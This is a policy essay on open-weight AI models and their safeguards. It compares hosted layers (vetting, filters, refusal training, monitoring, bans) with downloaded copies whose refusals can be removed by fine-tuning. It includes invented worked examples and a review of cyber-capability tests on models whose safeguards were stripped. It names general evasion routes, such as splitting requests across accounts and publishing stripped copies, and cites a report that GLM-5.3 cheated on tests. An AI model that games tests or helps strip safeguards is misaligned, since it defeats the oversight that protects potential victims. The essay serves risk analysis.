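# Removable AI safeguards: what they cost legitimate users, what misuse they prevent, and who would keep them

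## What the safeguards are and why a download puts them under the user's control

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as writing malicious software or making a chemical weapon. Developers train some safeguards into the model and place others around it. A company controls all of these safeguards when it runs the model on its own computers, but if it publishes the model for download, whoever downloads it gains that control. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published models this way.

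### Weights, open and hosted

A user who downloads a language model gets mostly a very large file of numbers. The model produces text by running its input through a long chain of calculations, and the learned numbers in those calculations are called weights. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. By the end, the weights hold nearly everything the model can do, along with any habits the developer has taught it. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, whereas training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

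An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but most of these models come without the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is more accurate. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and by less than a year according to Bengio and colleagues.

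### One request to a hosted model

Suppose someone asks GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model that OpenAI released in September 2026, for a program that will break into a company's payroll server. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's protections in some detail.

The request comes from an account, so OpenAI knows something about the sender before the model processes it. The model refuses a wider range of security questions from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk, and allows more from security researchers whom OpenAI has checked. Vetted access means giving a less restricted model only to people whose identity or purpose the provider has checked.

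Next, the message goes to an external filter, a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI's filter begins with a small, fast classifier that checks only the topic. It forwards messages about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry for closer inspection.

Another safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are part of the weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests built to get around its training, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a plain request for attack software succeeds. But Astra still failed to refuse some of them, which is why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone.

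If the model starts to answer anyway, a second, slower model sorts the draft answer by threat type and blocks it if it counts as high risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the calculations inside the model while it writes. If a suspicious pattern appears, the system stops sending the text to the user until another check clears it.

A patient user can get past all of this by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over several sessions or accounts, so providers also review past use. When investigators at Anthropic, which runs the hosted model Claude, find an abuser, the company closes the accounts involved and uses what it has learned to improve its filters. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five such cases, in which researchers had used Claude for advanced biology with possible weapons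 uses. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, with 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 succeeded. The total includes accounts banned for breaches of Anthropic's terms that don't involve harmful plans, such as use from countries it does not serve.

The layers don't stop all misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used Claude for a good deal of work before the company stopped them. In one, extortionists stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account check pointed to the victim instead of the attackers. Measures against misuse also usually block some legitimate use, which is called the misuse-use trade-off. OpenAI, for example, warns that its extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including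 defensive security work.

### The same request to a downloaded model

The same person could instead download gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, and type the same request into a copy on their own machine. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained the model to follow its safety policies by default, so an unmodified copy should refuse. No other safeguards apply unless the person has set them up.

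| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded copy on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Provider can restrict or vet the user | None |
| Input filter | Provider runs it | Only if the user installs one |
| Refusal training | Part of the weights | Part of the weights, until someone changes them |
| Output filter | Provider runs it | Only if the user installs one |
| Monitoring | Provider reviews use | Only what the user chooses to log |
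| Ban | Provider closes the account | No account to close |

Safety training still applies after a model's weights are released. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data also still works, because the downloaded model has the same gap in its knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release, which is slightly overstated by the guide's own account.

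The right-hand column describes a person running a model alone. A company that downloads the same weights and builds a customer service tool on them becomes a provider itself. It can require accounts, filter inputs and outputs, and ban people who abuse the tool, but nothing technical in the download makes it do so.

### What a download changes

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual protections do not carry over to open-weight models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

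Users can leave out a filter without tampering with the model, because the filter is a separate program and the model runs well without it. This is true even if the developer publishes a good filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable. Filters also use extra computing power, as Bengio and colleagues note, which gives even a well-meaning user a small reason to leave them out.

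Users can also change the weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. People often do this for legitimate reasons, but a model's refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, so changing the weights can also remove refusals. Removing them is now cheap and quick. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could do it, in one way or another, to all 21 of the popular open-weight models they tested. Refusals can also be lost by accident. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken refusals, so a firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork may make it less guarded without noticing.

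Hosted models differ less from downloaded ones on this point than on the others. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the programming interface, and Tse and colleagues observe that this can also override its safeguards. But the provider still runs the altered model and can switch it off.

A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Hugging Face and similar sites can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier for many casual abusers. Removal does little against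 someone who already has a copy or knows where to find one. A provider can also fix a hosted model for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

Finally, no central party can monitor how a downloaded model is used. The developer does not see the requests, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse and usually cannot trace a harmful output back to a person. Anthropic can count its bans and describe the operations it broke up because the traffic passes through its own computers. No one holds comparable records for downloaded models, which limits what anyone can know about their misuse and about the presumably much larger amount of honest use.

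### What honest users gain from having the weights

People had good reasons to want a model's weights before anyone thought of removing its refusals. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, attributes organisations' adoption of open-weight models to lower costs, data privacy and greater control.

If a hospital uses a downloaded model to help write up medical notes, the notes never leave the building and the system keeps working when the internet connection fails. The hospital pays for hardware and staff instead of paying a provider for each request, and it avoids the large expense of training a model from scratch. Running a model in-house doesn't always save money, because the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise. The hospital can also fine-tune the model on its own style of notes, just as others have adapted open-weight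 models to legal drafting or to minority languages that the big providers neglect.

Some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's safety claims far more thoroughly when they have the model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Sirisha Rambhatla, who co-led the study that broke the protections of all 21 models, still calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's account.

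Downloading a model also makes users less dependent on its provider. A provider can raise its prices, withdraw a model or close an account, but the user keeps the downloaded copy. Some accounts do seem to be closed by mistake, as 1,700 successful appeals at Anthropic suggest. Tse and colleagues argue that security teams can respond faster to an attack with a model on their own machines than with one that a handful of companies control. On a larger scale, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists fewer single points of failure and a wider spread of power among the benefits of downloadable models.

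These gains and the four difficulties largely have the same causes, so it is hard to see how to keep the gains and remove the difficulties. The hospital's notes are private because no provider reads the traffic, which also means no provider can catch abusers by reading it. A researcher can adapt the model because its weights can be changed, which also lets a user remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues judge that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. For stronger models, much depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible.

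### Who removes safeguards, and who might keep them

Not every user who can remove a safeguard will do so. Bengio and colleagues write that "many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards", and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Their point about incentive seems stronger than their point about skill.

A user's skill matters less than it once did, because one capable person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Tse and colleagues divide users into four tiers, from ordinary users who never modify the weights to actors with resources like a developer's, and stress that people in the lowest tier can download a model that someone in a higher tier has altered.

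When judging safeguards, it is more useful to group users by purpose and persistence than by skill. Good-faith users are people and organisations who use a model for lawful purposes and mean no harm. Casual misusers would cause harm if it were easy but will not spend much effort on it. Determined misusers have the motive and the means to get past obstacles. The boundaries between these groups are loose, and wanting fewer refusals does not by itself make someone a misuser. For example, a security tester whose employer has asked for a simulated break-in may want a model that answers the payroll-server question.

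Removable safeguards raise two questions. The first is how the balance between beneficial and malicious use changes when anyone who downloads a model can switch off its safeguards or train them away. A safeguard that fails against determined misusers might still stop casual ones, and it might also hinder good-faith users. The second is whether good-faith users would keep or install safeguards that were free and easy to get. The provider of a hosted model makes that choice for all its users, but whoever sets up a downloaded model makes the choice there, whether that is a hobbyist with a laptop or a small firm selling a homework helper to schools.

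## How a removable safeguard can still change the balance

A safeguard that anyone can remove still affects everyone who leaves it in place. It prevents harm if those people are mostly casual misusers, but mainly hinders them if they are mostly good-faith users. Only evidence can show which case is closer to the truth for open-weight models, and the theory mainly helps in working out what evidence to look for.

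### The misuse-use trade-off

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a series of stages. Someone must first have the capabilities to do harm, the misuse must then reach and hurt a victim, and others can respond afterwards. Measures against misuse can act at any stage.

Suppose a swindler wants a language model to write emails that will trick a particular accountant into giving up a password. The model's developer can train it to refuse, which limits the swindler's capabilities. The accountant's email provider can screen out the message, which limits the harm. The police can prosecute, which punishes the swindler and may discourage others.

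Refusal training and external filters act at the start of the chain of events leading to harm, when very little is known about what the user will do with the answer. Anderljung and Hazell note that a question about the most effective ways to hack a network could come from a burglar or from the network's own security staff. An email filter can use more information, such as the message itself and the sender's address. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally expect later measures to be better targeted, and they favour restricting capabilities mainly where later measures work badly, where the harm is very large, or where a precise restriction exists.

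Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions. In 2021 two researchers used drug-discovery software to search for poisons, and within hours they had a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, generated on an old laptop. Nobody wants to rely on treating the victims or jailing the culprit afterward. But to make a weapon from such a list, a poisoner still needs ingredients and laboratory equipment. Suppliers can screen orders for both, and that check works equally well whether the poisoner used a hosted model or a downloaded one.

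Nearly every measure of this kind also hinders some legitimate use. To weigh the two effects, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

- **Value ratio:** the total harm from misuse, divided by the total value of legitimate use.
- **Targetedness ratio:** the share of misuse that the measure catches, divided by the share of legitimate use that it catches by mistake, and then adjusted for how badly it disrupts each. (One sentence in the paper defines this ratio the other way up, but the formula has this form.)

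The product is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. If it is above 1, the measure does more good than harm, not counting the cost of running it.

Good targeting matters a great deal because legitimate uses usually far outnumber misuses. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI program for spotting AI-written text, which caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A misuse filter with the same error rates that blocked everything it flagged would stop 26% of misuses and 9% of legitimate uses. If blocking a misuse prevents as much harm as blocking a legitimate use causes, that filter does more good than harm only when there is more than about one misuse for every three legitimate uses. Misuse is presumably far rarer than that in real traffic, so a filter has to be much more accurate, or the misuse it stops has to be much worse than the inconvenience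 it causes.

A safeguard on a downloaded model is probably less precise than one on a hosted model, as well as removable. Providers of hosted models can target their safeguards better by vetting users and reviewing their past requests, which they can't do once a model is downloaded. They can also keep their detection methods secret, which makes the methods harder to evade, whereas anyone who downloads a filter can study it.

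In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Such a filter can still be useful. Anderljung and Hazell argue, in the case of the toxins, that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is worthwhile even if some get around the restriction.

### Marginal risk, and what to compare a model with

A filter prevents no harm if the people it stops would have done the same thing with another tool. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for estimating marginal risk that takes this into account. It has six steps:

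1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of Kapoor and colleagues' two examples was the automated search for software flaws, which an attacker can exploit and a defender can repair. Attackers had used automated tools for this search long before language models existed, and defenders had the same tools. In February 2024 the team knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open-weight models for it, and expected the models to help defenders too. The team judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming defenders would continue to have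 better access to the best tools.

That judgment predates April 2026, when two hosted models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute treats the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, so the fifth step now depends on how well they use it. An analyst would have to redo the whole assessment for each generation of models.

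Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about the other example, fake sexual images of real women, where they called the marginal risk considerable. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, and an automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can use it. These models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, victims have few good defences, and several real cases had already occurred.

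They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete, often because those studies did not establish how much harm was happening anyway. They acknowledge that their framework has no method for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The answer also depends heavily on what the risk is compared with. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, used a strict comparison in its 2024 study of open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from each of hosted models, other technology such as search engines, and models whose weights were already public.

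Comparing each new open-weight model only with the models already available can hide a growing total risk. If each release raised the total by 5%, to use an invented figure, every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, yet after 20 releases the total would be about 2.7 times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason and rejects such comparisons for open-weight releases in particular.

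Developers already use something like this reasoning. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes that standard as a moving target, and adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks made this kind of comparison with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. They remark that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for putting everyone's lives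 at risk.

Defenders of marginal risk reply that the measure is sound and the fault lies in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that where AI worsens an existing danger, the increase is usually the right thing to limit, as long as companies define the baseline clearly and state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or the riskiest models already available, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

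This reply seems right but incomplete. The two baselines suit different decisions. Comparing a model with what is already public shows how much difference one release would make, while comparing it with what was public at a fixed earlier date shows how much danger has built up. In the invented example, the twentieth release adds only 5% against the moving baseline, but against the fixed one it is part of a rise of about 170%.

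But somebody still has to act on the total, and no one is clearly responsible for it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely release a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. In 2024 the US government decided, in NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, to leave the release of weights unrestricted for the time being while it continued to evaluate models and built the capacity to respond. The agency accepted that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make an unsafe release wise. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models had been released, when it would be too late to withdraw them.

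For a removable safeguard, marginal risk is only the harm that a misuser could not have done some other way. A comparable unguarded model makes the safeguard pointless only if misusers know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A would-be misuser may try the best-known model, be refused, and give up.

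### A worked example with invented numbers

In a simple model, the value of a removable safeguard is the harm it stops misusers from causing when they do not remove it, minus the benefit that good-faith users who keep it lose through wrongful refusals. A wrongful refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. The numbers below are invented, and a "unit" is an arbitrary amount of benefit or harm.

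Suppose good-faith users would lose 100,000 units to wrongful refusals if they all kept the safeguard. Some of them, mostly those it hinders most, remove it, which halves the loss to 50,000 units.

In case A there are 1,000 casual misusers, each of whom would cause 100 units of harm. Removing the safeguard is enough of a nuisance that 90% of them don't bother. The safeguard therefore prevents 90,000 units of harm and causes 50,000, a net benefit of 40,000 units.

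In case B, 10 determined misusers would each cause 10,000 units of harm. The potential harm is 100,000 units, as in case A, but the safeguard prevents only 5% of it, or 5,000 units. Its burden on legitimate users is 50,000 units, so society is 45,000 units worse off than with no safeguard.

If someone publishes a copy of the model with its refusals removed, casual misusers only have to find and download it. In case A, the safeguard now stops just 30% of them and prevents 30,000 units of harm. The copy also helps honest people who were tired of being refused, so their loss falls to 25,000 units. The safeguard is still worth having, but its net benefit is only 5,000 units.

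| Situation | Harm prevented | Good-faith value lost | Net value of the safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Case A: 1,000 casual misusers | 90,000 | 50,000 | +40,000 |
| Case B: 10 determined misusers | 5,000 | 50,000 | −45,000 |
| Case A after someone publishes a stripped copy | 30,000 | 25,000 | +5,000 |

In case A, publishing the stripped copy adds 60,000 units of harm and gives good-faith users back 25,000, for a net harm of 35,000. In case B, publishing it would be an improvement, because the determined misusers were already getting through. If the copy doesn't change that, its main effect is to spare good-faith users 25,000 units of wrongful refusals.

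Removability can be an advantage. If nobody could remove this safeguard and it worked perfectly, it would prevent 100,000 units of harm in either case and cause good-faith users an equal loss, for a net value of zero. Case A comes out better than that because honest users take the trouble to remove the safeguard more often than casual misusers do. Removability does harm in case B, where the worst misusers are the most likely to remove the safeguard. The example leaves out vetting, which a hosted provider could use to try to lift the safeguard only for honest users.

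Real models have both kinds of misuser at once. With all 1,010 misusers and no stripped copy available, the safeguard prevents 95,000 of the 200,000 units of potential harm, while legitimate users lose the same 50,000 units, so it is clearly worth including. But the other 105,000 units of harm still occur, nearly all caused by ten people, and the model may still be too dangerous to release.

The result for case B depends on how much harm each determined misuser could do. If each could do more than 100,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, preventing 5% of that harm would outweigh the entire loss to honest users. The same arithmetic underlies Anderljung and Hazell's view that very large harms can justify blunt restrictions. It also means that a guess about a rare catastrophe can decide the answer, even if the other numbers are carefully estimated.

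In practice, the stripped copy matters most for open-weight models. Once one person has published it, from then on everyone else only has to search for it and download it. The NTIA noted in 2024 that free distribution of altered models limits the value of the original protections. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The third row of the table therefore describes a popular model better than the first does, at least qualitatively.

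With a stripped copy in circulation, case A breaks even when the safeguard holds back 25% of the casual misusers. At 30% it is worth having and at 20% it isn't, and nobody could tell those two apart by intuition. To replace the invented numbers, evidence would have to supply the following:

- how many casual and determined misusers there are, and how much harm each could do with the model beyond what other tools allow, which tests of stripped models can only partly show;
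- what share of each group leaves the safeguard in place, before and after stripped copies become easy to find;
- how much the safeguard reduces harm when people do leave it in place, since users can sometimes talk a model out of refusing;
- how much value good-faith users lose to wrongful refusals, and how much of it they recover by removing the safeguard or switching to a stripped copy.

The second item will probably be the hardest to measure, because a person who gives up after a refusal leaves no trace, especially when the model runs on their own computer.

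### When a good-faith user would keep or install a safeguard

The example took it for granted that some good-faith users keep the safeguard. Whether a particular one does should depend on what it brings that user, set against the effort, the delay and the wrongful refusals. The effort counts differently for a safeguard that comes with the model and for one that the user has to add:

- **Keep it** if the benefit to the user, plus the effort saved by not removing it, exceeds the cost of delay and wrongful refusals.
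- **Install it** if the benefit to the user exceeds the effort of installing it, plus the cost of delay and wrongful refusals.

Removing a model's built-in refusals takes effort, and so does installing an external filter. A lazy user may therefore keep the refusals for years and never install a filter that would be no more annoying.

A safeguard has almost no benefit for someone who runs a model alone at home and means no harm. A refusal to write malicious software, for example, does little to protect an honest programmer, who would have asked only for a legitimate reason. There are exceptions, such as bad medical advice or a child who borrows the computer. But in general, such a user encounters the safeguard only when it wrongly refuses a request, and would keep it mostly out of inertia. Whether these users keep it hardly affects how much misuse it prevents. In the worked example, the safeguard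 prevents harm only by stopping misusers who leave it in place.

A business that offers the model to strangers is in a different position, because some of them may be misusers and the filter would act on them. The small firm that sells a homework helper to schools is one example, again with invented figures. Each year, the tool has a 1% chance of giving a pupil seriously harmful help. Such an incident would cost the firm $200,000 in lost contracts and cost pupils and their families the equivalent of $1 million. A free filter would halve the chance.

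The filter is worth $1,000 a year to the firm, which is half of 1% of $200,000. It would cost the firm $500 in staff time for setup and maintenance, $300 for slower answers and $900 for homework questions that the filter wrongly blocks. These costs total $1,700, so the firm doesn't use it. Making the filter effortless to set up and maintain would save $500, but the other costs would still exceed the benefit to the firm by $200. The filter would also have been worth $5,000 a year to the pupils and families, so the firm has turned down a net gain of $4,300 for everyone combined.

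This can happen even if the firm isn't callous, because it has counted its own costs and benefits and left out the harm to third parties, as businesses routinely do. Some owners would consider that harm out of conscience, and some schools would insist on a filter before signing a contract. Otherwise, well-meaning people can leave a free, easy-to-use safety tool unused, and only studies of actual uptake can show how often they do.

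Keeping a safeguard can take work as well. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard evaluations often miss the change. A firm that adapts a model would have to test the altered version for safety, and perhaps repair it, to be sure of keeping the original safeguards.

The law can make firms count harm they would otherwise ignore. Anderljung and Hazell mention the US rule that lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. The rule shifts much of the loss from fraud to financial institutions, which gives them a reason to pay for security that protects their customers. A similar rule for AI would make the homework firm bear some of the $1 million. If it bore even a fifth, the filter would be worth $2,000 a year to the firm, and it would install it. For open-weight models, however, Kapoor and colleagues found no settled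 view of how developers and users should divide responsibility for safety. They advised developers to state which precautions they had taken and which they were leaving to others, and firms adopting a model to check what was already in place and negotiate for the rest.

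## Tests of what models can do once their safeguards are gone

The worked example used an invented, fixed figure for the harm each misuser could do. Researchers can get closer to a real figure by giving a model dangerous tasks and counting how many it completes. They have to remove or bypass the safeguards first, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task. Most published tests involve hacking, where success is fairly easy to check.

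### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers normally run safety tests on the model as they built it, but someone misusing an open-weight model may be running an altered copy. Casper and colleagues therefore consider tests of modified versions necessary for judging the real risk. The developer has to run these tests before release because it can't take the weights back afterwards.

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In the study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the company's researchers played the attacker and trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately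 flawed program to find hidden text.

The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's leading hosted models at the time. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level of danger at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards, so gpt-oss was presumably below that level even when trained for harm. The researchers also compared it with other open-weight models and found that it might add slightly to what those models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

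This is a stronger argument for release than a high refusal rate would have been, because it doesn't depend on the refusals working. But the researchers may not have found the worst case, since someone with more money, better data or a method invented later might get more out of the model than they did. OpenAI also had a stake in the answer because it wanted to publish the model.

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was safe enough to release dates from August 2025 and rested on comparisons with o3 and the open-weight models of that summer. Those models are now far behind the leading ones, so the finding is little evidence about any newer model. OpenAI hoped that other developers would copy the method, but the best-known tests of 2026 were less demanding. Testers ran open-weight models more or less as their developers had released them.

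### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Testers often express an open-weight model's ability as a lag behind hosted models. They find the hosted model with the most similar results and count the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of that gap. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with no security background, and the hardest called for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

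The institute also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack without help. It runs these tests on simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier, in November 2025.

Together, these comparisons give a lag of 4 to 7 months. The institute earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute considers the network result the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

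The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but equal to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Open-weight models seem to be relatively strong at hacking.

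They are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. That difference matters to an attacker who needs many attempts. Running the largest models privately is harder, since CAISI used rented servers with data-centre chips for GLM-5.2. That would not stop a criminal group, but it probably deters some people who would have asked a chatbot out of spite or curiosity.

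In late July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release within days. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models did so in six and seven.

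The gap was much wider in writing exploits, which are code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. The most serious kind lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best hosted models wrote exploits of this kind for an average of 20 out of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, while Kimi K3 wrote none.

### GLM-5.3

Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find security flaws, through practice in controlled environments, and warned that it was so good at this that the public release would have to wait two weeks.

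Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own results, which include a score on ExploitBench, the test of Chrome flaws that the government institutes also used. ExploitBench scores include partial credit for progress towards a full exploit. Mythos 5, in the last row of the table, is a version of Anthropic's Claude with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, and only vetted organisations can use it.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
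|---|---|---:|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open (planned at the time) | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen |

Scores from different testers are only roughly comparable. GLM-5.2, for instance, scored 24% in the joint British and American test and 21.4% in CAISI's own. But a gap that small can't explain a rise from 21% to 54% between two versions of the same model released about two months apart.

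Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. When the UK institute published its estimate in July, it cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview had made. On this one skill, an open-weight model had done so in under five months.

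GLM-5.3 was further behind on other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many hacking tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months before August, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. In Z.ai's own timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181 in two.

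A likely explanation is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for the kind of work that exploit tests measure, so it does better on them than on hacking as a whole. If so, the size of the gap depends a good deal on the test used. The British figures for 2025 and mid-2026 come from one institute and suggest that the gap narrowed over that period. Epoch's later and slightly larger figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch measures it differently.

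### Testers with something to sell

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to Claude and loses money when customers switch to cheap open-weight models. *when guardrails go wrong*, an essay in favour of open weights, accuses the sellers of closed models of sharply increasing their lobbying against open-weight competitors. Z.ai has an interest too, since warning that its model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's abilities. CAISI may not be neutral either, since it is a US government agency that measures Chinese models against American ones.

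Other organisations' findings support most of what Anthropic found about GLM-5.3. In a judgment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Irregular, a security research firm, gave it 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. It completed three of them at least once, the firm's strongest result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

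Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview has less support. It is consistent with Z.ai's own ExploitBench score but fits poorly with Epoch's index. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also describes GLM-5.3 as still trailing the leading models, though by then several of them were stronger than Mythos Preview.

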